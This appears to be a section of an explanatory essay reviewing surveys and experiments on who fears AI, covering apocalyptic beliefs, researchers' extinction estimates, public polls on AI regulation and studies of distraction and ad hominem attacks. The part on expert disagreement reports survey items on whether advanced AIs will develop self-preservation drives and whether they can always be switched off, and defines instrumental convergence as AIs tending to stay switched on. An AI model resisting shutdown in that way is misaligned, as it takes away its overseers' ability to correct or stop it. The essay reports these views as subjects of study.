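Psychologists can test whether the people who hold old apocalyptic beliefs are the ones who fear AI by asking people whether they expect the world to end and how much particular dangers worry them. Such surveys address the question more directly than historical comparisons, which can show only that AI warnings resemble older prophecies.

### Americans who expect the world to end

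The most thorough study is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...* (2026), by Matthew Billet of the University of California, Irvine, and three colleagues. After six pilot studies, they surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Of these, 28.9% expected the world to end within their lifetime, according to *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026).

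The researchers recruited for religious variety, so their sample isn't nationally representative. But a Pew survey reported by Aaron Earls of Lifeway Research found that 39% of Americans agreed that "we are living in the end times", including a quarter of those with no religion.

Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team measured five separate beliefs and compared them with people's responses to global risks, as UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describe:

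| Belief | What it measures | People who scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Saw risks as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Supported extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much they can affect the outcome | Accepted drastic government action more readily |
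| Feeling | Whether the end will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk, but also supported extreme action more |

Together, these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). The links remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracy theories.

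The study provides little evidence about AI in particular. Each participant answered questions about one of five kinds of risk, so only about 280 people answered about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. UC Irvine, Petrova and StudyFinds all give results for the five kinds together and none for AI alone. The "extreme actions" were spending 10% of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government, all far more drastic than any AI bill. Someone could reject all three and still want AI companies to publish their safety protocols.

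Some of the correlation may also arise because fear of AI raises people's scores on the scale, rather than the reverse. A person who hears Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and believes them will probably agree that humans could cause the end of the world, and perhaps that it could come soon.

Belief in a divine cause avoids most of this problem, because people usually get it from a religious tradition and not from news about technology. People who held this belief more strongly were less supportive of extreme action. If that also holds for AI, traditional belief in the end times would make people less likely to support restrictions, the opposite of what the apocalyptic explanation predicts. But evangelicals and Muslims, who scored high on belief in a divine cause, also expected the end sooner than nonreligious people did, and people who expected it sooner were more supportive of action.

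Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and a utopia will follow. That description seems to fit people building powerful AI in the hope of curing most diseases better than people who want to stop it.

### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

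These numbers are rough. When the team asked another group specifically about extinction or disempowerment through losing control of AI, the median rose to 10%, even though that is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but many of them probably had no settled estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such probabilities. The survey is also three years old, and researchers who have since seen much more capable models may have changed their minds in either direction.

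Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined what distinguishes experts who worry about existential risk from those who don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their views formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people could always switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, and gave safety research a higher priority.

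The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
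| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers responded very differently from everyone else to the first three statements. But the averages in the paper imply there were only seven of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. The groups were closer on the last statement, which 77% of all respondents agreed with. An expert can think the risks are overstated and still want somebody to work on them.

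Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the term at least fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

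People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that reading the literature would change a sceptic's mind. Field tested the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four passages, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions barely changed, which Field takes as a sign of firm worldviews. But only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

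### Religion, employers and shares

In Field's survey, people in industry answered much as academics did and were slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. This is weak evidence against the idea that people in the industry exaggerate the danger to sell AI, since in that case they might be expected to sound more worried than academics. But judging from the averages, only 14 respondents worked in industry, and that category would include an engineer at a bank as well as one at OpenAI.

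Field does not report the experts' religion, the names of their employers or the shares they own. No published survey appears to have recorded AI researchers' religion or shareholdings alongside their estimates of risk, so people who attribute the experts' fear, or lack of it, to religion or money are relying on individual cases. Even a survey that recorded these things would be hard to interpret, because worried researchers may choose to work for companies that talk about safety, just as funders choose people who already share their worry.

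If a survey were to find that the most worried researchers had grown up in churches that expected the end times, that wouldn't show that they were wrong. Such an upbringing might also make people quicker to take a real danger seriously when others found it absurd. Similarly, Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say that humans are warming the planet, and party loyalty explains much of the gap, but that doesn't tell us whether humans are warming it.

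The same reasoning applies to the sceptics, since Field's "controllable tool" cluster is as much a worldview as the other one. A correlation can still be a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold a view, because people with a shared background may not have reached it independently.

Researchers can also prejudge a belief by how they classify it. *Suspicious of AI?*, a psychology article, treats the claim that AI itself may eventually control humanity as one of two types of AI conspiracy theory. But the article defines conspiracy theories as claims about malicious groups that plot in secret, and a scientist can fear losing control of a machine without accusing anyone of plotting. If such a scientist scored high on "conspiracy beliefs" in a survey, the score would mostly reflect how the researchers had classified that fear.

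### The public on the pace of AI

Ordinary people's views are much better documented. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, about two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

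Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", by 76% to 54%, but this gap was smaller than on most American political issues. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. They differed more over the environment and competition with China. When it came to handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

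The party gap also depends on the question. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from the same month, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The document doesn't name the pollster, so its results deserve less weight than AP-NORC's.

Neither poll's published figures are broken down by religion, which would be the simplest way to test whether religious belief goes with fear of AI. Age provides an indirect clue. People under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and Billet's team found that belief in the end of the world also tends to be stronger among the young. This match is consistent with the apocalyptic explanation, but young people also have more working years ahead in which AI could take their jobs, and older evangelicals,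 whose belief in the end times doesn't fade with age, may not fear AI at all.

Fortune's interviews suggest that people can have several reasons at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, and also brought up the film *Terminator*. His main concern was about a technology that companies are trying to build, though a critic could quote the *Terminator* remark as proof that Hollywood produced his fear.

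### Who should write the rules

Polls usually ask about one thing at a time, which makes it easy to favour everything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

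- its aim, which was either safety or innovation;
- who was in charge, either governments or technology firms regulating themselves;
- whether the rules were national or international.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect on the choice. Safety had the largest effect, with participants choosing proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). The preference for governments over firms was about a quarter as large.

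Preferences also varied by country. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred governments to firms, people in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Participants overall had no clear preference for AI in the workplace, but they wanted governments in charge of its use in policing and war.

People who want AI regulated generally don't want technology companies to do it, but many would accept it. This is only loosely relevant to regulatory capture, because the firms in the experiment openly regulated themselves, while critics of capture fear that firms will quietly shape government rules. Participants might have reacted much more strongly to a proposal described as "government rules drafted by the largest AI company".

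Lundgren and Tallberg also looked at what predicted support for regulating AI in general. People who saw AI as risky supported it more, and so did people who knew more about AI, which counts against attributing the support to ignorance. Left–right ideology made no significant difference, and neither did trust in government or in technology firms. The correlation with perceived risk doesn't show where people got that perception, which could have come from an experiment, a sermon or a film.

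### Do people who want limits on AI want limits on speech?

The censorship explanation concerns officials and activists more than voters. If it described supporters of AI regulation in general, many of them should also want the government to control speech. A pollster could test this by asking the same people about both, but no published poll appears to have reported the comparison. Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026) included questions about limiting extreme speech online and about having a say in AI regulation. If the same people answered both, its data could allow at least a rough check.

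Indirect evidence mostly counts against a close connection between wanting to restrict AI and wanting to control speech. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans said the government should restrict false information online, even if that limits freedom of information. If a wish to control speech were driving support for AI limits, Republicans should be about as reluctant to support AI limits. But most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and they are about as likely as Democrats to want the government to keep it under human control.

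Lundgren and Tallberg's findings suggest the same. Trust in government did not predict support for AI regulation, and a person who wants officials to supervise speech presumably trusts the government a fair amount. But the experiment covered work, policing and war, not what chatbots may say. People who want limits on what chatbots say may well have different views about speech.

### Voters and lobbyists

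Critics of regulation sometimes write as if its supporters were all alike, and supporters sometimes cite polls as proof that the demand for rules is honest. A poll can show that millions of people are sincerely worried, like the "Baptists" in Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation, but not whether "bootleggers", who would profit from the rules, have joined them.

A truck driver who wants AI to slow down has no say over whether a federal bill lets evaluators certify themselves. The people who write such clauses have employers, clients and careers to consider, and there would be far too few of them to notice in a sample of 2,140 adults, even if they answered candidly. Their drafts and their conduct on particular bills are much better evidence of what they want.

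Lundgren and Tallberg found that even an elite defined only by high education, high income and a professional or managerial job put less weight on safety than the general public did, and more on having governments in charge. Lobbyists are a far more unusual group, so the public's motives can't be assumed to be theirs. Likewise, a company's selfish reasons for supporting a testing law don't make the voters who support it selfish or mistaken.

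### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics also often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that AI companies prefer talk of a distant catastrophe to questions about bias or copyright.

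*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ.

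The extinction headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms:

- In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as *more* capable of causing present harms too.
- In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.
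- In the third and largest, that decrease did not reappear.

Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. If companies talk about extinction to distract the public from bias and job losses, they are not succeeding with readers like these.

But a few minutes with five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The charge of distraction is also often about officials and funders, who have limited time and money. A Senate committee that holds three hearings on extinction has three fewer for discrimination, even if every senator still cares about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi did not study whether warnings about extinction divert time or money in this way.

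Participants in the second experiment were asked how powerful they thought AI was, which bears on the claim that warnings about AI work as advertising. The article doesn't discuss their answers, but the data are public, so anyone who makes that claim could check whether frightening headlines made AI seem more powerful.

### Wanting a rule and using the product anyway

Critics often call AI executives hypocrites for asking for limits while building the technology as fast as they can. An experiment in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* suggests that this combination can be ordinary. The researchers gave about half of 993 respondents information that unrestricted AI tools could erode students' quantitative skills. Before reading it, respondents on average believed that AI improved those skills, but afterwards they believed that it harmed them in the long run.

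Parents' demand for AI tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions increased. One plausible reason is that a parent who gives up the tools alone may put a child at a disadvantage, while a rule for everyone would not. AI companies make a similar argument about slowing down alone. The experiment shows that people can honestly want a restriction without first imposing it on themselves. It doesn't show that the companies' executives are sincere, and they have far more money at stake than a parent does.

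### Conflicts of interest and fraud

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's belief in a scientist's claim changes when a critic accuses the scientist of having a financial motive. They tested 439 college students and then 199 American adults. Participants read unfamiliar or invented claims, mostly about medicine, each attributed to a named researcher. In one, Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

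An extra sentence sometimes followed, saying, for example, that Dr. Martinez's study had no control group, that he had fabricated data, or that the maker of the powder had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. Participants then rated the claim on a six-point scale. They were told to rate whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the researcher. The table shows how much each kind of attack lowered the rating.

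| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher trained at a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

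The first four attacks had about the same effect, with no statistically significant differences between them. The last two had no reliable effect.

Barnes and colleagues had expected an attack on the evidence to work better than an accusation about money. It should have worked better, at least when the scientist was accused of inventing the data, because invented data give no support to a claim. A consulting fee is a reason for some doubt, but company funding made favourable results only about a quarter more common in drug trials. The participants gave either too much weight to the conflict of interest or too little to the fraud.

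If mentioning that a researcher owns shares does as much damage as correctly criticizing their experiment, a critic who only wants to win has little reason to learn how the experiment worked. This may help explain why accusations about motive are so common in arguments over AI. The tactic also works whether or not the claim being attacked is true. Barnes and colleagues note that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine.

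The weak effect of attacks on competence suggests that calling AI safety a cult might persuade fewer people than calling it a business strategy, since "cult" mainly questions the believers' judgement. But the experiment didn't test accusations of fanaticism, and an audience might react differently to those than to accusations of sloppiness.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. The participants had no earlier opinion about Dr. Martinez or his foot powder, while many people already have firm opinions about Amodei or Andreessen and would probably dismiss an accusation against their own side. The participants also hadn't known about the consulting fee, whereas most people who hear an AI executive's warning already know that he sells AI. David Sacks's reminder should therefore change their minds less than the sentence about Dr. Martinez changed the participants' minds.
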